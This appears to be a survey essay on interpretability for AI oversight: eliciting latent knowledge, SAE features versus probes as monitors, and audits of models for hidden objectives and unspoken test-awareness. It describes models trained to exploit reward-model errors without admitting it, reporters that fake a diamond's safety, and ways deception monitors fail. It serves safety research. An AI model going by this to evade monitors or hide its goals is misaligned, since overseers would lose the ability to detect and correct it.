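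De Blanc proposed a way to translate goals between small models and tried it on a corridor. A program models the corridor as four locations in a row, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It then discovers that there are five locations. De Blanc's method looks for the mapping between the two models that lets each predict the other's behaviour as well as possible. If $\phi_{ij}$ is the probability that new location $j$ corresponds to old location $i$, the value of the new location is

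$$U_{\text{new}}(j)=\sum_i U_{\text{old}}(i)\,\phi_{ij}$$

The best mapping matched the ends of the old corridor to the ends of the new one, so the goal became standing at the right-hand end of the five-location corridor, as most people would expect. It split the new middle location almost equally between the two old middle ones. If the goal had been to stand second from the left, standing in the middle of the new corridor would have counted as about half a success, and it is much harder to say whether that is right or wrong. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models.

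### Whether people have a definite specification

One objection to the first premise is that people have no definite specification to translate. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that "human values" are too underspecified to give a unique, fixed target, and that behaviour is incomplete evidence of what people value. This seems right, but this vagueness makes oversight harder, because there are more possible ways to translate a vague concept.

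Many of the things overseers want to know are also much more definite than "human values". In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) consider only plain questions, such as whether a diamond is still in a room. They think answers to such questions may be enough, because if AI systems keep people safe and give them time, people can work out later what else they want. They also argue that once it is unclear whether people are alive and healthy, something has already gone wrong.

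### Whether a system's categories will resemble ours

Wentworth and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about advanced AI, disagree about the second premise. Wentworth's theorem on natural latents gives conditions under which one agent's concepts translate into another's. In 2022 Yudkowsky called AI "utterly alien on a staggering scale" and doubted that its thoughts would translate into human ones. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (Wentworth, 2024) suggests that this one belief accounts for most of the difference between their forecasts. If human concepts had no faithful translation into a powerful system's categories, the system couldn't reliably follow instructions, and interpretability would give only weak clues that fail in new situations. Wentworth would then consider a 99% chance of doom reasonable. If most human concepts do have a fairly short translation, all the usual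 technical approaches become possible. Wentworth gives Yudkowsky's view a probability of about 10–20%.

Yudkowsky took a more moderate position in his reply than he had in 2022. He thinks a system's categories may well match ours where they serve only to predict the natural world, so finding thoughts about electrons wouldn't be surprising. He expects the match to be worse for concepts about possible actions, and worst for *reflective* concepts, whose boundaries depend on the makeup of whoever is thinking. "Easy to understand" is reflective because how easy a proof is depends on the reader. A system without anything like effort might instead sort proofs by which of seven methods work on them. Yudkowsky also counts human values and corrigibility (roughly, a willingness to accept correction) as reflective.

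The best answer to this is that a system has to model people to predict them. One commenter on Wentworth's post argues that an efficient model of human behaviour would include human values as fairly explicit variables, whether or not the system shared those values. Wentworth later said, similarly, that a system may need the human concept of "easy to understand" to predict humans, but wouldn't use it in its own thinking as people do. The argument that a system will learn our concepts is especially strong for language models, because they learn by predicting text that people wrote. This makes a good case that language models contain our categories among others, but a weaker case that they rely on them.

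*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* divides concepts by subject instead. Once a system can reliably recognise dogs and tables, its concepts of them probably won't become stranger as it improves, since there may be no better way to recognise a dog than by the features people use. Its concepts in physics and mathematics probably will become stranger, because people keep replacing their own concepts in these fields with more useful ones. People have replaced the physics of the ancient Greeks but kept much the same idea of a dog. Systems may also invent specialised concepts for particular tasks, as people did for chess.

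The experiments support the optimists on everyday objects. Language models group robins with sparrows much as people do, and the dimensions that recur across vision models are easier to interpret. AlphaZero learned many human chess concepts without seeing a human game. Probes also scored higher than SAEs on the bird photographs, which suggests that activations contain human concepts that the discovered features don't capture.

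Some evidence also supports Yudkowsky. AlphaZero's unfamiliar concepts concern plans, which fits the prediction about actions. Xu and colleagues found that language models matched people least closely on movement-related features of words, although this may only be because the models have no bodies. There is hardly any evidence on reflective concepts, which matter most to the dispute. The annotated collections cover birds, household objects, proteins and first letters, where even Yudkowsky's later position allows for a good match. High matching scores on these are therefore weak evidence about "harm" or "consent".

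### Whether a check needs a translation

Overseers could try to avoid translation by judging the system on something that means the same to them and to it, such as a camera's picture. But Arbital points out that if the diamond maximiser were rewarded for pictures of diamonds, it would earn just as much reward by taking over the camera and showing itself pictures.

Asking the system a question in English also requires translation, because its categories have to be converted into ours somewhere between its internal state and the answer. Reading a labelled feature has the same difficulty. Christiano and colleagues discuss an easy case, in which a single neuron tracks whether the diamond is in the room. Researchers would still have to rule out that the neuron tracks whether a person would think the diamond is there. In the hard cases, "diamond" is an extremely complicated function of the model's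 internals, and a search for that function could easily construct the concept instead of finding it.

A more successful objection is that the translation is allowed to leave a lot out. Suppose someone has put tiny machines in Bob's brain. If the machines make Bob say "7" when asked for a random number, Christiano and colleagues would accept "it was random" as an explanation, because people have no better account of such choices. But if a machine has replaced the part of Bob's brain that remembers facts, and it makes him say that the capital of France is Paris, then "Bob learned it in school" is plainly false. The overseers need to know that this explanation is wrong, even if they never get a description of the machine. This lowers the standard considerably, but the translation still has to be right about whether ordinary explanations hold in very unusual circumstances.

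### Two reporters that fit the same data

Christiano and colleagues made the fourth premise precise with an imaginary vault that guards a diamond. One model, the predictor, takes a plan of action and predicts what the vault's camera will show. A search program looks for plans whose predicted videos look good to people. Some of these plans protect the diamond, but others tamper with the camera. The predictor has to account for the tampering to predict the video correctly, so the information is somewhere inside it. Getting that information out is the problem of *eliciting latent knowledge*.

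The obvious method is to train a reporter, an additional part of the network that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions. People supply the right answers in cases simple enough for them to be sure. Let $s$ be the predictor's internal account of what will happen and $v(s)$ the video it predicts. Two very different reporters could result:

$$R_{\text{direct}}(q)=A\big(q,\,c(s)\big),\qquad R_{\text{human}}(q)=A\big(q,\,h(v(s))\big)$$

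Here $A$ answers question $q$ from a description of events that uses human concepts. The *direct translator* gets that description by applying a translation $c$ to the predictor's account. The *human simulator* gets it by working out $h$, what a person who watched the video would conclude. The table shows their answers to "Is the diamond in the room?"

| What happens | In the training data | Direct translator | Human simulator |
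|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief carries it past the camera | Yes | No | No |
| A thief tapes a crude photograph over the lens | Yes | No | No |
| A thief takes it after altering the camera's software, and the video looks perfect | No | No | Yes |

The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers whenever a person watching the video would be right. Those are also the only cases that people can label with confidence, so adding thousands more of them wouldn't distinguish the two reporters. Labeling mistakes could even favor the human simulator. If 10 labels in 1,000 were wrong because the video had fooled people, the direct translator would match 990 labels and the human simulator would match all 1,000.

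People could deliberately stage thefts that fool other people, then label them correctly. Training on these examples would rule out a reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer, but not one that simulates a viewer who thinks of every trick people know. A theft that used physics nobody understands would still fool that viewer. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a proposal based on pairs of worlds with identical videos, one with the diamond safe and one with it stolen. A human simulator has to give the same answer in both, so training could reward reporters whose answers differ. But a reporter could also earn that reward by varying its answers with some irrelevant detail that the camera doesn't show.

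### Which reporter is simpler to learn

When two solutions fit the data equally well, training often finds the simpler one. The direct translator may be simpler when the predictor's categories are close to ours, since it needs only a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms, while the human simulator needs a whole model of how people reason. The size of that model is fixed, but the definitions get longer the further the predictor's categories are from ours, so with a large enough mismatch, training may find the human simulator instead.

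Christiano and colleagues work this out for the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch between alive and dead according to fixed rules. The predictor tracks every cell. The people in this world see only how many cells are alive in each large block, and they think in terms of objects, such as one that "moves diagonally at speed 1". To translate, a reporter has to store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object. The smallest diagonal mover fits in a 3-by-3 square, so 9 bits are enough. An object that filled a 1,000-by-1,000 square could take up to a million bits, although the human rule for it might be no longer than the rule for the small one. If the objects are large enough and their patterns don't compress well, a reporter that simulates the people has a shorter description than one that translates for them.

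In a language model, the human simulator may be even easier to learn, because the model already has to predict what people would say and the reporter could reuse that ability. This complicates the optimistic view that models contain our concepts among others, because the knowledge of people that would help a direct translator also gives a human simulator most of what it needs.

One possible way to favour the translator is to look for odd patterns across many answers. Suppose a harmless-looking action lets a thief corrupt the camera. After that action, the predictor's model implies a 49% chance of tampering and a 1% chance that the vault saves the diamond, so the diamond looks safe about half the time. People who don't know what the action does would think tampering and a safe diamond equally likely explanations. The human simulator would report each in about 25% of cases, and almost never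 both together. If the two were independent, as they are in the predictor's model, both would occur in about 6% of cases. A more elaborate simulator could learn to hide this pattern, but Christiano and colleagues say their argument that it could do so easily is far from conclusive.

They also wanted a method that works regardless of how the predictor works inside, so they rejected a proposal if they found one plausible way it could fail. In practice, training may often produce the honest reporter. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, cite earlier experiments in which a strong model trained on a weaker model's answers corrected some of its mistakes, perhaps because the truth was simpler to learn than the errors. Systematic errors, such as those caused by a person's blind spots, are harder for a model to avoid learning.

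Harris and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to judge users' answers to one-digit sums, with rewards that often favoured agreeing with a wrong answer. Each prompt told the model how suggestible its evaluator was. When the prompt described an evaluator stricter than any in training, the model wrongly agreed 21.6% of the time, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without the descriptions. Three of the nine training runs failed to learn the strict behaviour. The result is encouraging, but the model and the evaluators share the concept of a correct sum, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when their categories differ.

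### How a rare failure becomes a likely one

Even if the premises are true, it follows only that a system *can* pass the check and do the wrong thing. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) derives conditions for this in three simplified settings. The conditions depend on how accurate the alignment technique is and on what people really value. A translation that fails very rarely might seem good enough.

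The danger of a rare translation error depends on how the system chooses what to do. Suppose a translation from the model's categories into human concepts wrongly approves one harmful plan in a million. Overseers who test 10,000 random plans have a 99% chance of seeing no failure, but a search program that considers 100 million plans will find about 100 of them. If the task is to protect a diamond, and faking its safety is easier than protecting it, those plans may well score best. The program would then choose one without any intention to deceive. For a system that considers far fewer plans, the failure rate on ordinary cases is a much better guide to how often it will choose a harmful one.

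### Three kinds of mismatch and the errors they cause

Suppose overseers monitor 1,000 conversations for deception. In 50 of them the system deceives the user, 40 times with plain lies and 10 times with statements that are true but misleading. The monitor relies on the feature the overseers have found for "deception", and the table shows what could happen with three mismatches.

| Mismatch | Conversations flagged | Deceptive ones among them | Error it encourages |
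|---|---|---|---|
| Missing concept | 0 | 0 | Treating silence as safety |
| Shifted boundary | 40 | 40 | Trusting success on plain lies to carry over to subtler cases |
| Wrong label | 60 | 3 | Acting on alarms about something else |

A *missing concept* means that no available category corresponds to deception, so the monitor never raises an alarm. The system may lack the concept, or the SAE may have missed it, since an SAE can fail to find a concept that a probe detects easily. People may also lack a concept that the system uses. This is harder to notice because nobody will have written a test for a category they have never thought of.

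With a *shifted boundary*, the feature detects every plain lie but no misleading truths, so it would get a perfect score on a test of only plain lies and honest conversations. Carbon-14 is the same kind of case, as is "short" for the feature that seems to detect words starting with S. Testing borderline cases would reveal the shift, but somebody has to decide the right answers, and people will sometimes disagree about what counts as deception.

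A feature has a *wrong label* when it consistently tracks something other than what the label says. Here the feature responds to deception as a topic, so it flags detective stories and advice about fraud. Only 5% of the conversations it flags are deceptive, the same share as in the whole set. It could still pass a test whose deceptive examples were all stories about swindlers. The human simulator also has a wrong label, since its "the diamond is safe" means "a person would think the diamond is safe". Overseers could easily change the label once someone noticed the mistake, but they would still have no monitor for deception.

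## Monitors and audits that rely on labelled features

Researchers have tested real features on two oversight tasks. One is to detect something known in advance, such as a request for help with a crime. The other is to discover something about a model that nobody had thought to test for. Features have mostly done worse than simpler methods at detection. Their results at discovery are mixed, and some of the best recent discoveries came from NLAs instead.

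### Detecting harmful requests

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared how well SAE features and ordinary probes could tell from Gemma 2 9B's activations whether a user was asking for something harmful. They put some harmful requests inside jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model comply, and some inside innocent tasks, such as counting the words in a text. They labelled the jailbreaks harmful, whether or not the model complied, and the innocent tasks harmless. They trained on 4,046 examples and also tested on 3,850 prompts from other collections, with different jailbreaks and innocent tasks.

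The monitors' score, AUROC, is the chance that a monitor gives a random harmful prompt a higher value than a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5. An ordinary linear probe scored 1.0 on the training examples and about 0.999 on new kinds of prompt. The best single SAE feature couldn't fit the training examples. Combinations of about 20 features fit them and also did well on similar prompts, but were distinctly worse than the probe on the new kinds. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

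The researchers had expected features to do better on new kinds of prompts, because a few clean concepts should be less likely to pick up accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples. To check whether the SAE had lost relevant information, they also trained a linear probe on its reconstructions. This probe's AUROC was lower than that of the probe on the original activations, by 0.002 on similar prompts and 0.048 on the new kinds. On the new kinds, it misranked about 50 pairs of prompts in 1,000, compared with about one in 1,000 for the original probe.

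The comparison is slightly unfair to SAEs, because SAEs had helped improve the probe's training data. One of the SAE features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless collection contained questions, so the researchers removed this and other differences in format before comparing the methods.

### 113 tasks and 500 concepts

A single task could be unusually bad for SAEs. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, therefore collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline ran on the front page. They used Gemma 2 9B's activation on the last token of each text. For each task, they ranked every feature $i$ by how much its average value differs between the two answers:

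$$\left|\frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{j\in T_1}z_{j,i}-\frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{j\in T_0}z_{j,i}\right|$$

Here $z_{j,i}$ is the feature's value on text $j$, $T_1$ contains the $n_1$ training texts with the answer "yes", and $T_0$ contains the $n_0$ texts with the answer "no". A simple classifier then used the top 16 or 128 features.

Trying many SAEs and reporting only the best test score overstates how well they work. To avoid this, the researchers chose the best method for each task on one set of data and scored it on another. They did this first with five ordinary methods, then with SAE classifiers as additional options. An SAE classifier was chosen for 14 of the 113 tasks, but the average test score fell slightly, so some of those wins were probably luck.

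They then tried conditions in which a ready-made list of concepts ought to help: as few as two training examples, one answer much rarer than the other, or up to half of the training labels flipped at random. SAEs gave no meaningful average improvement in any of these. On eight tasks with altered test texts, some in a different language, SAE classifiers often generalised worse than ordinary logistic regression.

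*Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* reports that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once the researchers compared them with a strong enough ordinary method. An Anthropic study of biology-related misuse found a slight advantage for SAE features when its classifier used each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt. According to Lamsiyah and colleagues, the apparent advantage of such classifiers shrinks when the ordinary probe can also use the whole text.

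*AxBench* (2025) is a benchmark for detecting concepts and steering models towards them. A language model writes its texts by answering an instruction while bringing in a given concept, if possible without copying words from the concept's definition. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) summarises the results for 500 concepts. Four ordinary methods, including logistic regression and asking a language model, detected the concepts better than the SAE did. In the steering test, a model had to bring a concept into its answer, for example the Golden Gate Bridge when asked where to go today. A language model judged whether the answer was fluent, relevant and about the concept. Asking for the concept in the prompt and fine-tuning both worked better than turning up an SAE feature.

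*Steering LLMs?* disputes the steering result, reporting that SAEs come close to LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning, when a supervised procedure chooses and labels the features. That fits the finding by Arad and colleagues that features differ greatly in how much they affect the output, so a poor choice of feature can make an SAE look useless. But the procedure needs labelled examples, so although its success shows that the SAE contains useful directions, it is much weaker evidence that someone could find them by reading ordinary labels.

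### Whether splitting and absorption explain the gap

Splitting and absorption would both produce results like these. Suppose a feature labelled "harmful request" is active on 700 of 1,000 harmful prompts, while the other 300 activate features for weapons or fraud instead. The general feature has a recall of 0.70, but at least one of the three features is active on every prompt. Now suppose that 300 of the next 1,000 harmful prompts are about poisons and activate a fourth feature instead of any of these three. A monitor that uses only the first three would miss all 300. Smith and colleagues similarly found that combinations of features did well on familiar prompts and worse on new ones.

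A linear probe could avoid this. Absorption stops the general feature from firing on poison requests, but the activation can still contain the full direction for harmful requests. A probe along that direction would then score a poison request as highly as any other harmful request.

Chanin and colleagues tested this explanation directly, but only on the first letters of words, where the probe detected that "short" starts with S and the feature for S did not. The studies of harmful requests and the 113 tasks didn't test it. Smith and colleagues list several possible causes. Harmful intent may not be a combination of a few simpler concepts, the SAE may have learned those concepts badly or missed some, or accidental patterns may have features just as clean as the real ones. They guess that more than one of these applies. Absorption can't easily explain the whole gap, because a probe on the reconstructions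 did worse than one on the original activations, and absorption needn't make the reconstruction worse.

Kantamneni and colleagues checked whether misleading features explained why SAE classifiers generalised badly on three tasks. They had one language model label the top eight features for each task and another rank the labels by relevance. For the task of spotting the phrase "living room", a feature for living rooms ranked first and one for objects used in scientific experiments ranked last. Keeping only the top-ranked feature helped slightly on this task and one other, raising AUROC on the altered texts by 0.024 and 0.052 respectively. The third task, recognising politicians, seemed to need all eight features.

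### The search for a hidden objective

Detection tests start with a concept chosen in advance. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it, without giving them a concept to start from. The researchers had first trained the model on made-up documents about 52 errors supposedly made by reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these errors without admitting it. For example, it added chocolate to recipes and avoided telling people to see a doctor.

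The three teams with access to the training data found the objective, and the fourth, which had no access, failed. SAE features helped, but so did an ordinary search of the training data by meaning. When Anthropic later gave the task to AI agents, the agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the same data as the model and failed with one whose training data left out the made-up documents. The SAE may therefore have worked mainly as a complicated way to search for documents that revealed the objective.

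Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the game in 2026 with an SAE and an NLA trained only on general data, using another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, as the auditor. With the NLA, the auditor could discover that the model under audit was knowingly exploiting errors in reward models, even when the auditor had no training data to search. The SAE did not reliably help in any version of the test. It had features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but apparently none for the idea that connects them.

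The NLA began as a copy of the audited model, so its weights already contained what the model had learned from the documents. This advantage is fair, since overseers could also start from a copy when auditing a real model. The choice of layer also mattered, because NLAs for a later layer mentioned particular habits but not reward models. An auditor who picked that layer would have missed the main point.

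In one version of the audit, plain search was the best tool. When the auditor could search only the early training data, which contained the made-up documents, it often found them almost immediately, and the NLA added nothing. When it could also search the later training data, it did worse, because it expected the fault to be there and mostly searched that data instead.

### What the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 found

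Anthropic used NLAs to study Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one conversation, the NLA's explanations suggested that the model represented the user as a Russian speaker before any obvious clue had appeared. When the researchers changed the user's later mention of vodka to champagne, the model still answered in Russian. They then looked at five conversations, each with a switch to a different language. In all five, the explanations mentioned the language of the eventual answer long before the switch, and hardly mentioned other foreign languages.

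This suggested that someone might have translated prompts in the training data into English but left the answers in the original language. Training on such pairs would encourage a model to look for signs of a user's "real" language. The researchers searched the training data and found such examples. This evidence is convincing because it doesn't depend on the NLA, although removing those examples and retraining would be an even better test.

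SAE features also helped researchers check a finding about Opus 4.6. They had the model solve an arithmetic problem with a tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's explanations suggested that the model had relied on an answer it worked out beforehand. They mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy without planning to deceive anyone. The researchers then traced how individual features affected the answer. A feature for "ends in 91" was already active while the model read the problem, and it outweighed a feature for "ends in 92" on the tool's result.

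The audit also looked for cases in which the model suspected a test without saying so, because a model that suspects a test may behave better than in ordinary use. For each conversation, the researchers took NLA explanations at 50 random tokens of the model's responses and counted the model as aware if any explanation mentioned a test. An automatic grader judged the explanations, and it agreed with people on 97% of 186 of them. In 10 of 16 evaluations, the model counted as aware in more than 5% of conversations, and in seven of those ten the model itself never mentioned a test.

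Nobody can observe what the model believed, so the researchers checked whether the measure rose and fell when it should:

- *Ordinary use*: only 2 of 50 coding conversations counted as aware, and both were about designing evaluations.
- *Steering*: adding a direction for "this is a test" to the activations raised the measure on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the measure.
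- *Realism*: rewriting the prompts to look more like real requests lowered the measure or left it unchanged on all 11 evaluations, though several of the differences could be chance.

The steering result is probably the weakest of these, since the NLA may just have described the direction that the researchers added. The realistic prompts are better evidence because they changed only the text. Together the checks support comparisons between evaluations, but the percentages don't show how often the model suspected a test. Each conversation has 50 explanations, so if one explanation in 1,000 mentioned a test by mistake, about 5% of conversations would count as showing awareness.

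The measure can also miss a lot. In an evaluation that gives the model a chance to commit blackmail, the model voiced suspicion more often than the NLA detected it. If signs of suspicion appeared at only 1% of tokens, a random sample of 50 would miss them about 60% of the time. But even explanations for tokens right next to a voiced suspicion didn't mention it, so sampling isn't the only problem.

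### Whether features are better for discovery

Peng and colleagues offer an explanation for the mixed record. In detection and steering, people start with a concept they can already name, and they have many other ways to act on it. In discovery, the SAE supplies candidate concepts, which an ordinary probe can't do. In one of their examples, researchers trained an SAE on representations of texts, then looked for features that predicted how much readers engaged with a news headline, without deciding beforehand what to look for. Peng and colleagues also suggest that SAEs detect concepts badly because a reconstruction contains less information than the original activation, which fits the loss that Smith and colleagues measured.

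Their advice about known concepts has held up fairly well. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend starting with a supervised probe for detection and, for steering, comparing any SAE with plain directions. In one benchmark for controlling the language of a model's answers, plain directions scored 84.5 and SAE-based ones 42.3, but the two used different layers, which may explain part of the gap. *Steering LLMs?* is a partial exception because its supervised procedure made SAEs competitive at acting on known concepts.

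SAEs don't always help with discovery. They didn't help in the 2026 version of the auditing game, which was a discovery task. An SAE can only help find concepts that are in its dictionary, and one trained on general data may have no feature for something rare. Even a more common concept may be missing, since SAEs trained from different random starts often learn different features.

The headline study and the question-mark feature are also discoveries about texts, which are easier to make than discoveries about what a model is trying to do. Smith and colleagues note that an SAE for one model can help clean the data for a different model. SAEs may not be necessary even for this, since Kantamneni and colleagues found similar faults in datasets by training an ordinary probe and reading the texts it scored highest.

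So the distinction is a good guide to which method to try first, but it doesn't guarantee that features will reveal what matters. Deception is a difficult case in between, because overseers can name it but may not have enough reliable examples to train a probe that works on unfamiliar kinds. Smith and colleagues mention that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, compared the two methods on deceptive behaviour and found that ordinary probes did better there too.

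### Checks on a label that people depend on

In the Opus 4.6 audit, the auditors used a reading to decide what to look for, and other evidence to check whether the reading was right. Labels should be checked in the same way. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a label as a hypothesis about a feature's behaviour, which people can test by changing the feature and seeing whether the model responds as they would expect from the label.

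Such an experiment can easily change more than the feature. Suppose an SAE explains 80% of the variance in an activation. If researchers switch off one feature and put the edited reconstruction back into the model, they also remove everything in the other 20%, and either change could be responsible for what happens next. They can avoid this by adding only the difference that the edit makes to the original activation:

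$$x'=x+W_{\text{dec}}(z'-z)$$

Here $z$ holds the original feature values and $z'$ the edited ones. Editing this way keeps whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. The edit still has to have a larger effect than random edits of the same size. It may also act through a route the model doesn't normally use, so training data can provide separate evidence, as it did for the language switches.

A monitor's misses are harder to measure than its false alarms. Suppose 100 conversations in a million are harmful, and a monitor flags 70 of them along with 930 harmless ones. Reviewers who read all 1,000 flagged conversations can calculate the monitor's precision, 0.07, but they won't see the 30 harmful conversations it missed among the other 999,000. If they read 10,000 of those at random, they would have only about a one-in-four chance of finding any. To estimate recall, they need a set of known harmful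 cases, including some unlike those used to choose the feature.

The average quality of a dictionary's labels can also mislead readers about the labels they will see. Suppose 9,900 features have accurate labels and are each active on one token in 10,000, while another 100 features make no sense and are each active on a tenth of all tokens. Although 99% of the labels are accurate, a typical token activates about one feature with an accurate label and ten that make no sense. Smith and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting an average that weights each feature's score by how often the feature is active.

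### How far laboratories rely on features now

After these results, the Google DeepMind team made fundamental SAE research a lower priority. It kept SAEs as a tool, especially for investigating strange behaviour, but no longer expected them to transform the field. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues described a broader change in the team's aims in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team had moved from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models towards solving particular safety problems and measuring progress on them.

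*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar shift at Anthropic. The interpretability team's main long-term goal was to break models into understandable components and describe how these produce behaviour. It now concentrates more on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including monitoring for misbehaviour that a model doesn't mention and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

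One reason for the change is that models' written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This makes it more urgent to monitor activations, but a monitor can use a probe or an NLA as well as labelled features. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider too much computation for every token of a large training run, whereas SAEs and probes might need little enough. They plan to use NLAs in future audits to look for cases where a model recognises a test without saying so.

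Some newer methods use discovered categories without naming them. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved Jacobian lens, a method that translates an activation into a ranked list of words. The improved version sorts activations into clusters, fits a separate matrix to each, and learns how much weight each cluster should get. In practice, the weights mostly discard clusters that give poor readings. Nobody has to label the clusters, so mislabelling can't cause errors at that stage, although people still have to interpret the resulting words.

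Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, thinks researchers may not need a learned dictionary at all. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the image model InceptionV1 were easy to interpret. Cammarata reports that 99–100% of them are after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, but presents this as a working hypothesis. If it also holds for language models, overseers could label neurons directly and avoid the gaps that SAE training creates, though they would still have to test whether each label fits.
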